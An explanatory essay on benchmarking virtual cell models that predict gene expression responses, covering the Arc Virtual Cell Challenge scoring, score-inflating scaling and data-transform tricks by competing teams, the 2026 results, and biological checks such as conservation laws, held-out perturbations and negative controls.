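The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, runs an annual competition for such models. In 2025, entrants predicted the effects of turning down genes in human embryonic stem cells. The institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* describes three scores: the average error, the overlap between the predicted and measured lists of changed genes, and how well the predictions distinguished one perturbation from another. Almost every model had a higher average error than the baseline. The rules did not penalise this, so the top teams concentrated on the other two scores.

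That left a weakness in the discrimination score, which checks whether a prediction is closer to the true effect of its own perturbation than to the effects of the others. Distance here means the sum of the absolute differences over all genes. Suppose perturbation A changes two genes by (4, 0), perturbation B changes them by (0, 1), and a model predicts (1, 0.5) for A:

| Prediction for A | Distance to A | Distance to B | Closer to |
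|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5) | 3.5 | 1.5 | B |
| multiplied by 4: (4, 2) | 2 | 5 | A |
| multiplied by 400: (400, 200) | 596 | 599 | A |

Multiplying the prediction by 400 makes it absurd but gives it a perfect discrimination score. In *Effects of Distance Metrics and Scaling on the Perturbation Discrimination Score*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed that as the multiplier grows, the score depends more on the direction of the change and less on its size. They consider this a property of the geometry, not a trick, and recommend scores that ignore size or fix it in advance. Their own third-placed competition entry used such scaling.

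Other transformations were harder to defend. *Arc Virtual Cell Challenge part 2* (gmdbioinformatics, 2025) reported that transformed random data sometimes outscored the top models. *Virtual Cell Challenge Shenanigans* (claudiachu99) reported that some teams appeared to have submitted untreated cells as raw counts and treated cells as logarithms. A gene with a count of 10 in both would then seem to drop to 2.4, so many genes would appear to change even though their expression had not.

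For 2026, the organisers used six scores and a harder task. According to Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026), entrants saw only untreated cells from each new cell line and had to predict its response to turning down particular genes. Illumina (2026), a maker of DNA sequencing machines, won with the help of its own large atlas of perturbed cells. Two independent researchers who used only public data came second.

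DeepTech深科技's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026) reports that the top five teams in Arc's virtual cell competition started from measured responses in other cell lines and adjusted them. This was possible because 298 of the 300 test genes already had such data. The adjustments were too small. For the same gene, the leading models' predictions for different cell lines had a similarity of 0.77 to 0.89, while the measured responses had a similarity of 0.55. The models also predicted too many changes. An experiment typically changed the expression of 22 to 44 genes, but Illumina's model predicted about 500 changes.

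### Rules with exceptions

Biologists cannot use a law to reject an individual prediction of gene expression, but they can check it against rules that correct predictions usually follow. Suppose one prediction in five is wrong, and that 4 percent of correct predictions and 40 percent of wrong ones break a certain rule. Among 1,000 predictions, 32 correct ones and 80 wrong ones break the rule, so a prediction that breaks it has a 71 percent chance of being wrong. A prediction that breaks a conservation law is certainly wrong, because no correct prediction breaks one.

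Simple baselines such as the additive rule test a model's average performance. A model that loses to one isn't worth using for that task, but the loss doesn't show which of its predictions are wrong. A prediction that contradicts the additive rule may reflect a genuine interaction. Building the rule into a model as a hard constraint would make those interactions impossible to find, whereas building in conservation of mass excludes only errors.

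Held-out perturbations, which researchers measure but keep out of the training data, provide experimental results to compare with a model's predictions. They can expose any kind of error larger than the experimental noise, including errors that would leave a conserved total unchanged. But they cover only measured cases, while a conservation law also applies to untested cells. The test is most convincing when researchers make the prediction before the experiment. Wang and colleagues used CellGemma to search 15,000 compounds for ones that would make thyroid cancer cells display more of a protein that engineered immune cells can attack. Laboratory tests on compounds absent from the training data found some that worked, although the effect varied between cell lines.

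Known pathway directions are closer in form to a physical check. Turning down a gene should lower its own RNA, and turning down a gene that suppresses another should raise the other's RNA. But the cell may compensate through a different pathway, or the experimental tool may fail to turn the gene down. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues did not remove perturbations that had left their own target unchanged, so a model could be marked wrong for predicting the correct direction. The check is also less independent for models that already use a database of known gene functions, such as GEARS, one of the seven they tested.

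Predicting whether a gene's expression will rise or fall can also be too easy. In *Rethinking Perturbation Prediction Baselines*, Sun, Zhu and Chen predicted that each gene would change in the direction it had most often changed under other perturbations. This method was 62 to 80 percent accurate on curated benchmarks, but its accuracy fell sharply on the full, unfiltered data.

Negative controls are perturbations that should do nothing. In a dataset for Genentech's *BioReasoning Challenge 2026*, the controls are immune cells in which biologists have disabled genes for smell receptors. Someone could use a model to predict the effects of disabling the same genes and count the predicted changes. A few changes would not prove an error, because some smell receptors are active outside the nose and the editing itself can disturb a cell. But if the model predicted hundreds of changed genes for nearly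 every control, it would probably also predict too many changes when other genes are disabled.
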